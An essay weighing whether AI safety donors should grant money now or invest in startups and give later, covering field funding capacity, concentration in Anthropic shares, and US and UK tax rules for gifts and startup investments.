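The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows why some safety work has to be funded before it is needed. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the site in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to work out what had happened. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving had helped to start and had granted $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. A donor who first became interested in August 2026 could not have put together a comparable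 team in time, however much money they offered.

Some funding opportunities last only weeks. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant probably would not have happened if her team had moved more slowly.

Political opportunities such as elections have fixed dates. The 2026 American midterm elections have already passed, and a donor whose shares pay out in late 2033 will also miss the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. Early money may influence which policies politicians consider at all, and later donors would have to spend more to change a debate in which people have already taken sides. This argument is strongest for donors who can fund lobbying or campaigns, which many foundations can't or won't do.

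New large donors will probably begin by giving more to existing organisations, because they won't have staff who can find founders and help them start something new. A $100,000 grant to a new project in 2026 may help it become one of the organisations these donors can choose from. The same amount given in 2033 to an organisation that already receives $20 million a year would raise its budget by half a percent.

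Independent donors may have an unusual advantage now. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's own marginal safety grants, because they include work that this funder is poorly placed to support. Watchdogs that need to stay independent of AI companies also need donors with no ties to those companies. If thousands of Anthropic employees begin giving independently, they may fill some of these gaps, but their money would still be tied to an AI company.

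The case for granting now is about the best early projects, so it doesn't apply to a donor who can't find a good grant. Someone who would otherwise give to a large, well-funded organisation has less reason to hurry.

### Manifund's 53-fold grant

Manifund has tried to estimate the value of finding a project early. Its example is Timaeus, which began in 2023 as a six-month project on how structure forms inside AI models as they train. That August, Timaeus received $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, who each get a budget to grant as they see fit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it another $455,000 that autumn. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

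Manifund then supposes that the 2023 donors had bought tradable credit for Timaeus's achievements, much as investors buy shares. It attributes 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, to Timaeus. That is 53 times the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023, so the regrantors' $143,000 stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had given away in total.

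The multiple depends on crediting Timaeus with 20% of the money. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and crediting it with half of the money would raise the multiple to 133x, while crediting it with 5% would lower it to 13x. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sells the same amount of credit each year, and ignores dilution. If the donors of 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each received a fifth of the credit in new shares, the 2023 donors would have kept about half of their original percentage, and their multiple would have been about 27x.

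Nobody owned such credit or could have sold it, so the regrantors do not have $7.6 million to give again. The calculation measures how much money Timaeus's successor later attracted, which is evidence of good work only to the extent that Coefficient Giving judged the work correctly. Research budgets are a cost, and the multiple will still be 53x even if Resolution spends $160 million and discovers nothing useful.

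Part of the increase also comes from the growth of the whole field. If safety giving grew 1.6-fold a year from 2023 to 2026, an organisation that kept the same share of the money would show a 4.1x return. Manifund also says that Timaeus, the example it chose, may be the best safety grant of 2023 by this measure, so the figure doesn't show how the average early grant performed.

Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says the first grant, $143,000 from Manifund, let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. The much larger second grant came within months, so the project might well have gone ahead without the first. A reasonable estimate of the good the first grant did would start with the value of those extra months and add something for the chance that the founders would have given up while waiting.

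### Too few grantmakers

AI safety funders already have trouble spending their money. By one count, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI grants at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. He said that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

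The strongest reason for a large funder to wait is that no one has time yet to find a use for some of its money. That money would otherwise sit idle, so the funder loses nothing by investing it in the meantime. This reason is weaker for a donor with $100,000, who can find one promising researcher personally or give the money to a regrantor.

Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. In a passage The Counterfactual quoted, Julian Hazell, then one of the team's grantmakers, wrote that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, the field could absorb much more money without wasting it. But Hazell was judging his own team's grants, and most were too recent for anyone to know their results.

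At the end of 2025, three investigators on that team were handling the $140 million, or about $47 million each. At the same rate, a field that gave away $12 billion a year would need around 260 investigators, at least four times the highest estimate of how many it has now. Training that many people in seven years seems possible, but only if funders start soon. Early grants could also pay for this training.

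The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes spending the money on mass media and politics instead, where studios, advertisers and campaigns already know how to spend large sums. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000.

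If this is right, a later dollar will lose less of its value to crowding. But the field may be able to absorb more money without using it well. Its largest media project so far, the documentary *The AI Doc*, had excellent reviews and an Oscar-winning director, yet by The Counterfactual's calculation it sold only about 64,000 tickets in the United States. A billion-dollar campaign would reach many more people, but no one knows how many of them would change their vote. In a spring 2026 poll, AI came near the bottom of a list of 30 issues that voters cared about.

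Better knowledge is also a reason to wait. By 2033, donors will know which of today's research programmes produced anything, and they will be able to study the AI systems that worry them instead of guessing what those systems will look like. But some of this knowledge depends on someone paying for early attempts, so donors would learn much less if everyone waited.

### Buying computing power late

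When AI can do most of a safety researcher's job, a donor could sell shares and pay to run thousands of copies of an advanced model to test safety methods, search for flaws in new models and check each other's work. This would avoid hiring people, which is slow. The best time to do it would be when AI progress is fastest, since the models would be most capable and safety research most urgent.

The person who made the $1.6 billion estimate thinks that paying AI systems to do safety research could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars, and would tentatively spend most of the field's money on it. The plan could fail if AI companies keep their best models and chips for themselves, or raise prices until even a large sum buys very little. Funders would also need a way to decide what thousands of AI systems should work on and to check whether they are hiding mistakes. Very few people have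 worked on these problems.

The same author has compared the options by how much each would reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

| Use of $1 billion held today | Reduction in takeover risk |
|---|---|
| More grants to safety non-profits now | 0.15 percentage points |
| Investing at the average rate for safety donors, then buying computing power | 0.04 points |
| Investing much better than average, then buying computing power | About 0.1 points |

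The author considers the figures for computing power very unstable. These figures already include the investment's growth, so they correspond to m × g × v in the break-even condition. On these numbers, an invested dollar does 27% to 67% as much good as one granted today, so a donor with one more dollar should grant it now. The author agrees that the field is spending too slowly.

The author favors saving most of the money for computing power because the author thinks non-profits can't use it all. Their needs from now until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take only about $7 billion of today's money, and more than $100 billion is available.

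But the $7 billion figure depends on donors' investments doubling every year while spending grows 1.6-fold. At a 7% return, the same spending over just seven years would require about $59 billion. Safety non-profits probably couldn't use that much either, since the last year's spending alone would be around $32 billion. Even so, the claim that the field has far more money than it needs is much weaker unless donors' investments do extraordinarily well.

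### The 400-fold claim

In the author's even more extreme forecast for investors, someone who invests very cleverly, takes large risks and pays no tax until superintelligence arrives could expect their share of the world's wealth to grow 400-fold. Hedge fund fees might halve that figure, and the forecast leaves out the risk that a government takes the money.

The argument assumes that AI companies will grow from about 4% of the world's wealth to 60%, which would multiply an average AI investor's share by 15. Better investment choices and leverage (borrowed money that increases both gains and losses) would have to multiply that by about another 27. The author expects a smaller total gain from Anthropic. If the company grew from just under 0.3% of world wealth to 13%, while new shares halved existing owners' stakes, its current shareholders' share of world wealth would grow about 22-fold.

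Commenters doubted almost every step. One pointed out that leverage can wipe out an investor if the world turns out only slightly different from what they expected. Another argued that the best investments can't take hundreds of billions of dollars, and that some of the rise to 60% will come from new private companies that outsiders can buy only after most of the growth. A reader disputed the author's claim that two AI hedge funds were growing about fivefold a year, saying that one was growing far more slowly. The author conceded that the 400-fold figure was unstable and that the post had not justified it.

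A donor should give the figure very little weight. Even a sound estimate would be an average that depends on a few enormous successes, and other donors who own AI shares would be rich in those same cases. The figure also doesn't support a seed investment, because the strategy involves trading in and out of large positions and a seed investor can't trade at all.

### Too many donors own Anthropic

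Although the author values later money highly, they advise Anthropic shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they can, because philanthropists concerned with AI safety already depend heavily on the company. If 7% of Anthropic will pay for safety work, that stake is nearly all the money the author expects the field to have.

The shares fell 13% on the second day of trading, according to Faisal. For a 7% stake, that is a loss of about $16 billion, equal to ten years of safety giving at the current rate.

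As in the earlier two-world example, a dollar is most useful when other donors are short of money, which here means when Anthropic does badly. The field experienced something like this when FTX collapsed. By one participant's account, many people had left their jobs to start safety projects when FTX money became available in 2022. After the collapse, funding returned to its old level, with many more people competing for it. A dollar held outside FTX would have done more good than usual that winter.

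A longer argument for selling, also from 2026, relies more on the claim that other AI investments, bought with leverage, offer higher returns than Anthropic. Its author considers this about five times as important as the overexposure, but some of the author's collaborators dispute that. The case for diversifying seems much stronger, because it doesn't require finding a better investment.

Anthropic's success could change the value of money for safety work in other ways. If Anthropic makes the leading models, safety researchers might get better access to them, making it easier to turn money into useful AI labour. But Anthropic would also do some of the easiest safety work, leaving donors to fund work on harder problems. The argument for selling assumes these effects are too small and uncertain to matter.

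Selling has drawbacks. By a quick estimate, which the argument's author considers unreliable, selling 10% of Anthropic's shares over six months would lower the price by 8%. Investors might also lose confidence if they saw the founders sell. Some readers objected to the suggested replacement investments on moral grounds. They argued that money for chip companies might speed up AI, and that owning AI shares of any kind gives donors a reason to hope for a boom and play down the danger.

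Someone choosing a new investment for later giving can avoid these costs by not buying Anthropic shares. A seed stake in a startup that tests AI systems adds less to the field's dependence on Anthropic, though it may add some if Anthropic is one of its main customers.

### A crowded and an uncrowded future

A rough value of v needs an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its usefulness. The analysis that put AI safety's fortune at around $100 billion also suggests that doubling annual safety giving would roughly halve the good that the next dollar does. Growth in the field works the other way, because twice as many good researchers and organisations can use twice as much money equally well. Together these give

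v = K × C ÷ S

- S is annual safety giving at the later date divided by annual giving today.
- C is the growth in how much money the field can use well.
- K is the gain from better knowledge.

Suppose that by December 2033 the field can use twice as much money as now (C = 2) and that better knowledge makes each grant 25% more useful (K = 1.25). In the crowded future, donors have a $105 billion fortune and spend a tenth of it each year on top of today's giving, which brings the total to about $12 billion a year. In the middle future, the fortune is $40 billion and annual giving reaches $5.6 billion. In the uncrowded future, AI shares fall or their owners prefer other causes, and annual giving only doubles, to $3.2 billion.

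The table shows the multiple that a seed investment made now would need to return to match a grant today, assuming 80% of the proceeds go to safety and the company itself does no good. The last two columns adjust for the chance that the money arrives after transformative AI. They use the earlier estimates that a payout after seven years has a 43% chance of arriving in time under the Metaculus forecast and a 93% chance under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

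| Future | v if the money arrives in time | Break-even multiple if it certainly does | Under the Metaculus forecast | Under the Forecasting Research Institute's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.33 | 3.8x | 8.7x | 4.0x |
| Middle | 0.71 | 1.8x | 4.1x | 1.9x |
| Uncrowded | 1.25 | 1.0x | 2.3x | 1.1x |

In the crowded future, investing in an average startup (2x to 2.6x before fund fees) does worse than making a grant today, even if transformative AI is certain to come after the payout. In the uncrowded future, investing does clearly better under the long forecast and about as well under the Metaculus forecast.

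The estimates of v depend heavily on the halving rule. If doubling the money reduced the good of the next dollar by only about 30%, v in the crowded future would be 0.65 instead of 0.33. If Coefficient's technical team is right that tripling its grants did not lower their quality, and the same holds at a much larger scale, v would be 1.25 in all three futures. But if the field trains no extra grantmakers or researchers and can use no more money than it does now, v in the crowded future falls to 0.17.

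These values of v assume an ordinary safety grant. A donor who has found a new project that nobody else will fund has a better-than-average use for the money now. If that project does three times as much good as an ordinary grant, and no similar one will be available in 2033, v falls to 0.11 in the crowded future and 0.42 in the uncrowded one. The startup would then have to return 3x even in the uncrowded future, and even if the money were certain to arrive in time.

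## How are grants and investments taxed?

In the break-even condition, m is the return after tax, but the examples so far have not calculated the tax. For an American donor who gives shares directly to charity, tax has little effect on the choice between granting now and investing. It matters more if the startup fails, if the gift is too large to deduct in full, or if the donor sells the shares first or wants to fund political work. British rules favour startup investors much more than American rules do. The American rules below are federal and apply to 2026 unless another date is given.

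### The deduction after the 2025 tax law

A charitable deduction lets donors subtract their gifts from the income they pay tax on. Each $100 deducted saves $35 for someone whose top tax rate is 35%. To deduct a large gift, a donor has to itemize, which means listing deductions one by one instead of taking a standard amount ($15,750 for a single person in 2025).

A law enacted on 4 July 2025 made the charitable deduction less generous from 2026. *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025) explains that donors who itemize can now deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income (AGI), which is roughly their income before deductions. Someone with an AGI of $500,000 who gives $100,000 can therefore deduct $97,500, and this limit raises their tax by $875. The limit applies to every kind of gift, according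 to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025).

The floor applies each year, so it favours a few large gifts over many small ones. The blog Larry's Tax Law gives the example of a couple who earn $5 million and give $22,500. Their floor is $25,000, so they can't deduct any of the gift that year or carry it forward. Our donor with an AGI of $500,000 would lose $12,500 of deductions by giving $20,000 in each of five years, compared with $2,500 by giving $100,000 at once. The donor can avoid the repeated floor by contributing the full sum to a donor-advised fund in one year and recommending grants over the next five.

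The new law also limits the value of deductions, but only for people in the top tax bracket, who pay 37% on their highest income. They lose 2/37 of the deductions that would have reduced income taxed at that rate, so each $100 of those deductions saves them $35 instead of $37.

Older limits on how much a donor can deduct in a year still apply. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lists limits of 60% of adjusted gross income (AGI) for cash gifts to public charities and generally 30% for gifts to private foundations. Donors can usually carry any excess forward for up to five years. The 2025 law made the 60% limit permanent.

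### What $100 of income can deliver

Suppose a donor earns $100, pays 37% tax on it and can deduct gifts at 35%. If we ignore the floor and the income limits, they can give about $97 now. The deduction saves them $34, so the gift costs them $63, which is what they had left after tax.

If they invest the $63 instead and it returns 2.5x, they can give the resulting $157.50 in shares to charity, plus the tax they save by doing so, for a total of $242. That is 2.5 times $97, and the same holds for any multiple. Tax doesn't favor giving now or giving later, because it reduces both amounts by the same proportion.

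This result holds only if the donor also gives away the later tax saving. If they spend it on themselves, charity receives $157.50, or 1.6 times what it would have received from a gift today.

The neutrality also fails if the donor's tax rate changes. Suppose they leave a well-paid job to do safety research, and their rate has fallen to 24% by the time they give. The 2.5x investment then delivers $207 instead of $242, or 14% less. Someone who pays 24% now and expects to deduct at 35% later gains by waiting. They could give $100 today or $292 after a 2.5x return, an effective multiple of 2.9x. A donor who expects their income to fall is therefore better off claiming the deduction early, even if the charity gets the money later.

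### Gifts that are not deductible

A donor who pays a researcher directly, as in the first example of a $100,000 grant, gets no deduction. The IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, which covers 2025 tax returns, excludes gifts to specific individuals, including money given through a charity but reserved for one person. The donor can deduct a gift to a charity that funds researchers, as long as the charity decides who receives the money.

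American donors generally can't deduct gifts to foreign organisations, apart from some in Canada, Mexico and Israel. An American charity can use deductible donations to pay for a foreign group's project if it approves the project as part of its own work and keeps control of the funds. This matters for AI safety because many researchers work outside the United States, including in London.

The IRS also doesn't allow deductions for gifts to civic leagues or to groups whose purpose is to lobby for changes in the law. These include 501(c)(4)s, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. They can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and many campaigns for AI regulation use this form.

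Our donor can give a 501(c)(4) only $63 of their $100, compared with $97 for a charity. A dollar of advocacy therefore has to do at least 1.54 times as much good as a dollar of charitable work to be the better gift. That is possible, since advocacy may attract less money from Anthropic's shareholders than technical research does. The ratio stays the same if the donor invests first and gives the shares later, so the lost deduction doesn't favor either giving now or waiting.

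### Giving shares instead of cash

A donor who gives appreciated shares to charity normally pays no capital gains tax on the increase in value, and neither does the charity when it sells them. The donor can usually deduct the full market value if they have held the shares for more than a year, but only what they paid if they have held them for a year or less.

The table shows the IRS rules for donating shares that have gained value, with the yearly deduction limit as a percentage of adjusted gross income (AGI). Donor-advised funds normally fall under the public charity rules, because a public charity runs them.

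| Gift | Public charity or donor-advised fund | Most private foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Full amount, up to 60% | Full amount, up to 30% |
| Listed shares held over a year | Market value, up to 30% | Market value, up to 20% |
| Unlisted shares held over a year | Market value, up to 30% | Cost, up to 20% |
| Shares held a year or less | Cost, up to 50% | Cost, up to 30% |

The rule on unlisted shares can be very expensive for someone with their own foundation. If a $100,000 stake in a startup has grown to $2 million, the donor can deduct up to $2 million by giving it to a donor-advised fund, but only $100,000 by giving it to the foundation. At a 35% tax rate, the difference is worth $665,000 if the donor has enough income to use the full deduction.

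Private trading does not solve this problem. According to ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024), the IRS holds that price quotations must be available on an established securities market, so quotations from brokerage firms are not enough. Prices on a private marketplace such as Hiive would probably not qualify either. Anthropic's shares now have a Nasdaq price, but a lock-up may still complicate the deduction.

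A donor who values private shares at 150% or more of their correct value, and underpays their tax by more than $5,000 as a result, may owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The penalty rises to 40% if the claimed value is at least double the correct one. Gornall and Strebulaev's study suggests that headline startup valuations are often too high by about enough to trigger the 20% penalty. For example, a donor who claims $300,000 for a stake worth $200,000 underpays by $35,000 and may owe another $7,000. An independent appraisal reduces this risk, and the rules generally require one for large gifts of private shares.

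To take the deduction, the donor must also give up their entire interest in each share. A donor who gives voting stock to a charity but keeps the voting rights can't deduct the gift, so one who wants to influence an AI company through those votes has to choose between keeping them and taking the deduction.

If a donor gives shares when a sale of the company is already practically certain, the IRS can tax the donor on the gain as if they had sold the shares. A donor who promises to give shares after an exit can't take a deduction until they deliver the shares. However, someone who borrows money and gives it away can deduct the gift in the year they make it, even if they repay the loan much later.

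### Selling first, and the relief for small companies

Some donors have to sell before they give, because a buyer pays cash for the whole company or the charity can't accept private shares. Without special relief, a high-income American pays up to 23.8% on a long-term gain: a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. State taxes may add more. At 23.8%, the tax reduces a 2.5x return to 2.14x, and our donor's later gift from $242 to $208.

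Investors in small companies can often avoid this tax. San José State University's *§1202 Partial exclusion for gain from certain small business stock* reproduces the statute with the 2025 changes marked. For shares acquired after 4 July 2025, the law exempts half the gain after three years, three-quarters after four years and all after five. For older shares, investors have to wait more than five years for any exemption.

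The next table shows the effect on $100,000 of qualifying shares that sell for $250,000. The taxable part of the gain can be taxed at 28% instead of 20%, plus the 3.8% tax, so the calculation uses 31.8% for sales after three and four years.

| Time held | Taxable gain | Tax | Left to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three years | $150,000 | $35,700 | $214,300 |
| Three years | $75,000 | $23,850 | $226,150 |
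| Four years | $37,500 | $11,925 | $238,075 |
| Five years or more | None | None | $250,000 |

An investor who could sell at the same price after three years or five would keep 10.5% more by waiting until year five, or about 5% more for each year of delay. If delay reduces the value of a dollar by more than that each year, selling early and paying the tax is better. A donor who can give the shares directly does not face this choice.

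To qualify, the company must be an American corporation with no more than $75 million in gross assets immediately after it issues the shares, including the money raised. Most seed investments easily meet this limit. Walker's median company raises about $41 million across its seed, Series A and Series B rounds, so even its Series B investors could qualify. Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026 was too large, as was Anthropic's $124 million Series A, which took place when the limit was $50 million. An American who bought Anthropic shares in that round and sold them at the listing price would keep about 247 times their money after federal tax, instead of 324 times.

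The investor must also buy the shares from the company, so someone who buys them from an earlier investor gets no relief. A donor who invests through a partnership can get the relief if they join before the partnership buys the shares and stay until it sells them. A simple agreement for future equity, the contract that Ralston's fund uses, may not count as stock until it converts, in which case the five years would start only at conversion.

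Some safety companies may not qualify for the relief because of what they sell. It excludes consulting, engineering and any business whose main asset is the reputation or skill of its employees. Selling software for monitoring AI agents should be allowed, but having experts test models by hand may count as consulting.

For each company, an investor can exempt gains of up to $15 million or ten times what they paid for the shares they sell that year, whichever is greater. The amended statute still contains the ten-times alternative, although Cilluffo and colleagues report that the 2025 law removed it. With a $100,000 stake, gains exceed the $15 million limit only if the return is above 151x.

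The tax relief on qualifying shares is especially useful to someone who plans to reinvest the proceeds, because tax on the sale would otherwise leave less for the next investment. An investor who has held qualifying shares for more than six months can also postpone the tax by putting the proceeds into another qualifying company within 60 days, though that leaves a donor very little time to find another safety startup.

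### When the startup fails

A failed investment leaves the donor with nothing to donate, but it may reduce their tax. Individuals can deduct capital losses from capital gains without limit, and then from up to $3,000 of other income a year. A donor who loses $100,000 and has no gains would need 34 years to use the whole loss. A donor with large gains could save up to $23,800 in tax straight away and give that to charity.

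In the Norwegian distribution, losses on the investments that lost money average 55 cents per dollar invested across the whole portfolio. A donor who gives away all the winners and uses all the losses to offset other gains taxed at 23.8% would add about 0.13x to the average return, raising it from 2.38x to 2.51x. But many donors could have avoided tax on those other gains anyway by donating the shares that produced them, so the benefit is usually smaller.

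Section 1244 of the tax code allows larger deductions for losses on stock in very small companies. A single person can deduct up to $50,000 of these losses a year from ordinary income, and a married couple filing together up to $100,000. At a 37% rate, deducting $50,000 would save $18,500 in tax. The relief generally covers only stock that a company issues before it has raised more than $1 million by selling shares, so most investors in a $4.1 million seed round won't get it. Earlier investors may not get it either if the company shuts down before their agreement for future equity turns into stock.

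If shares have lost value without becoming worthless, a donor can save more tax by selling them and giving the cash than by giving the shares. The IRS allows a deduction only for the shares' current value. Suppose a $100,000 stake has fallen to $30,000. Donating it saves $10,500 in tax. Selling it and donating the cash saves the same amount and also leaves a $70,000 loss, which could save another $16,660 if the donor has enough capital gains to offset.

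### Investing through a donor-advised fund

Our donor could put $97 into a donor-advised fund today and have the fund invest it. The investment grows tax-free, so a 2.5x return again produces $242. The donor gets the deduction now, which lets them invest more at the start, but they get no further deduction when the money reaches a charity.

The two routes differ when the return is very high or very low. Suppose the donor has an AGI of $1 million a year and $100,000 of after-tax money to invest. Because of the tax deduction, that $100,000 pays for a contribution of about $154,000 to a donor-advised fund.

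| Result of the investment | Total for charity if the donor invests personally | Total for charity through a donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | Up to $37,000, from tax relief on the loss | Nothing |
| 2.5x | $385,000 | $385,000 |
| 50x | $6.0 million | $7.7 million |

At 50x, the personal investor has $5 million of shares but can deduct only $300,000 of them a year. Carrying the excess forward for five more years brings the total deduction to $1.8 million, and the rest of the gift is not deductible. The investor could give the shares away more slowly, but that would delay the safety work. If the shares qualify for the full small-company relief, the investor could instead sell them without tax and give cash under the 60% limit, which would raise the total to about $6.3 million.

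The income limits matter most for the very successful investments that produce most of a startup portfolio's return. On tax alone, this favours a donor-advised fund for someone who can get one to make the investment.

Buying a startup's shares through a donor-advised fund may be difficult. To deduct the contribution, the donor needs a written statement that the sponsoring charity has exclusive legal control over the assets, so the sponsor can refuse to buy the shares. Many sponsors offer a choice of ordinary investment funds. Some sponsors will hold private shares, but often only for larger accounts, and they may charge extra.

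A donor can also buy the shares personally and give them to a donor-advised fund after a year, if the company and the sponsor agree. They can then deduct the shares' appraised value while it still fits under the income limit, and any later growth is untaxed. However, they get no tax relief on a later loss, and they can no longer use the money for themselves or for 501(c)(4) lobbying. They may also feel less pressure to give the money to charities soon.

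### Program-related investments by foundations

Private foundations usually have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year on grants and other charitable work, including program-related investments. Under section 4944 of the tax code, a program-related investment must have a mainly charitable purpose. Making money can't be a significant purpose, and supporting lobbying or election campaigns can't be a purpose at all.

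An investment can earn a large profit and still pass the test. It matters more whether an investor who cared only about profit would probably have made the investment on the same terms. An investment in Goodfire's seed round would be hard to defend because Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, invested in the same round.

Treasury regulations from 2016 give an example that fits some safety work better. A foundation buys shares in a company that will develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people. Commercial investors won't fund the project because its expected return is too low. The company agrees to sell the vaccine at an affordable price and publish its research. A foundation might make a similar case for a startup building a tool to detect deceptive AI models, if the startup promised to publish its methods and couldn't raise the money from commercial investors.

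The legal test therefore favours companies with a high d, which tend to have lower expected returns.

Suppose a foundation with $10 million has to pay out $500,000 this year, and puts $100,000 of that into a safety startup. It then needs to pay out only $400,000 more in grants and other charitable payments. If the startup returns $500,000 seven years later, the foundation must add the original $100,000 to that year's required payout. The $400,000 profit goes into the endowment and can stay invested. The foundation also pays a 1.39% tax on its investment income, or about $5,600 on this profit.

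A foundation that gives away only the required minimum is choosing between investing in the startup and making the grants it would otherwise make this year. Its investment has to meet the same break-even condition as any other donor's.

### Other investments by foundations

A foundation can also buy startup shares with its endowment, and this is often called a mission-related investment. The purchase doesn't count towards the payout, so the foundation still makes the same grants this year. The shares replace something else in the endowment, such as an index fund. Buying shares in a safety startup this way can therefore be worthwhile even if a grant would do more good, as long as the shares do more good than the fund.

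The foundation's managers have to invest with ordinary care and prudence. If an investment puts the foundation's charitable work at risk, the foundation can owe a tax of 10% of the investment for each year the risk lasts, and managers who knew about the risk can owe tax too. The rule doesn't ban investing in startups. A $100,000 seed investment is 1% of a $10 million endowment, so losing all of it would hardly affect the foundation's grants. In 2015 the IRS confirmed that managers can accept a lower return on an investment that supports the foundation's charitable purpose.

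Another rule limits how much of a company a foundation can own. Together with its main donors, managers and their families, it can usually hold up to 20% of a business's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the business. A foundation that owns no more than 2% generally complies, whatever its donors own. If it receives too many shares as a gift, it normally has five years to dispose of the excess. Similar limits apply to donor-advised funds, but not to program-related investments.

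An ordinary seed investor with 0.41% of a company is far below these limits. The limits matter more to a founder who wants to give a large stake to their own foundation. Selling the shares to the foundation would also be hard, because US law generally prohibits sales between a foundation and its main donors, even at a fair price.

### British donors

In Britain, when a donor gives £80 under Gift Aid, the charity can claim another £20 from the government. A donor who pays 45% income tax can also claim back £25, so giving the charity £100 costs them £55. They would keep the same £55 from £100 of earnings after income tax, so the charity can receive the full £100 they earned.

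Britain also subsidises startup investments directly. In the 2025–26 tax year, the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme (SEIS) cut investors' income tax by 50% of what they invested, on up to £200,000 a year. The Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS), which covers larger companies, gave 30% on up to £1 million, with a higher limit for some research-heavy companies. Investors must generally hold the shares for at least three years to keep the relief. They then pay no capital gains tax when they sell qualifying shares, and can deduct much of any loss from their income.

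With SEIS, the donor's £55 buys £110 of shares, because the government returns half the price. If the shares hold their value, the donor can later sell them for £110 and use Gift Aid to give £200 to charity, as long as they have enough income taxed at 45% that year. With EIS, the donor can give about £143 for the same £55. To match a grant, the startup needs half the usual multiple under SEIS and 70% of it under EIS. The break-even multiple after seven years falls from 1.8x to 0.9x under SEIS or 1.25x under EIS, assuming that money loses 5% of its value for each year the donor waits to give it, 80% of the proceeds go to safety work and the company does no good itself.

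A donor whose investment is very successful will not get the full benefit, because Gift Aid also depends on how much tax the donor has paid, and donors can't carry unused relief forward. SEIS is also limited to very young companies, which can raise no more than £250,000 each through the scheme. A donor could use it for a new British startup that tests AI models, but probably not for an American company raising a typical $4.1 million seed round.

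## Will the returns be given to AI safety work?

Tax relief can halve the multiple a startup needs, but only if the donor still gives the money away once the shares pay out. The examples so far mostly assumed that 80% of the proceeds would reach AI safety work (g in the break-even condition). The gift can lose value in four ways. The donor may keep the money, give it to another cause, or give it so late that it does less good, and creditors, a divorce or the donor's death may stop the gift. These losses compound, so losing 10% in each way leaves 66%. A donor who grants the money today avoids all four.

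### Do people keep their pledges?

The best-known promise of this kind is the Giving Pledge, whose members say they will give away at least half of their wealth over their lifetimes. It began in 2010 with 40 signatories and now has nearly 260. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, which found that the combined wealth of the original American members grew by 283% in 15 years. Much of their giving went to private foundations, which can hold the money for a long time.

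Growth of 283% in 15 years is about 9.4% a year. If the members' investments earned 12% a year, their gifts, taxes and personal spending together took only about 2.4% of their wealth each year. Giving slowly doesn't break the pledge, which sets no deadline before death. The figures are therefore weak evidence that rich donors break their promises, but much better evidence that they take decades to keep them. For someone who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s, a delay that long may be little different from a broken promise, because the money would arrive too late.

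Even a reliable dropout rate for yearly giving pledges would be only a rough guide to whether an investor will give their returns to AI safety work. Members of Giving What We Can, a community of donors within effective altruism, typically pledge to give 10% of their income every year. Keeping that pledge depends on habit, and a member who stops giving will notice within months. An investor who plans to donate returns has to keep a single promise years after making it, when the sum may be far larger than anything they have given before.

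Even if only a small share of investors abandon their plan to give each year, the total adds up over the life of a startup. If 3% abandon it each year, 81% will still intend to give after seven years and 74% after ten. At 10% a year, those figures fall to 48% and 35%.

What donors do after a very large gain matters most. In the Norwegian distribution, the best 1% of investments produce $0.83 of the $2.38 returned per dollar. An investor who gives away every ordinary return but keeps half of any return above 51x has a g of 83%, even though they would break their promise on one investment in 100.

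### What Anthropic's founders have promised

According to Canelakes, Anthropic describes its founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

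A company's lawyers would probably want a founder's pledge to be worded as non-binding whether or not the founder was sincere, so the wording is weak evidence of what the founder will do. But it means that a charity could not sue over a broken pledge, and that the founder's heirs would not have to honour it.

Each founder could give away 98% of their stake without losing their shared control of the company, which removes one common reason to delay giving. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a joint company, and Sataua notes that each keeps a place in it by retaining 2% of the shares they held at the listing.

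Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares to a nonprofit and can't take them back, whereas the founders can still change their minds. According to KSL, the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the shares, so outsiders can't check what it must spend the money on or how fast.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund looks similar but gives charities much less protection. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace (*Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026) that such a company does not have to give anything away, and that Anthropic could take all the money back. The fund's first announced commitment, reported by UA.News, is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, about 0.3% of the fund's value at the listing price.

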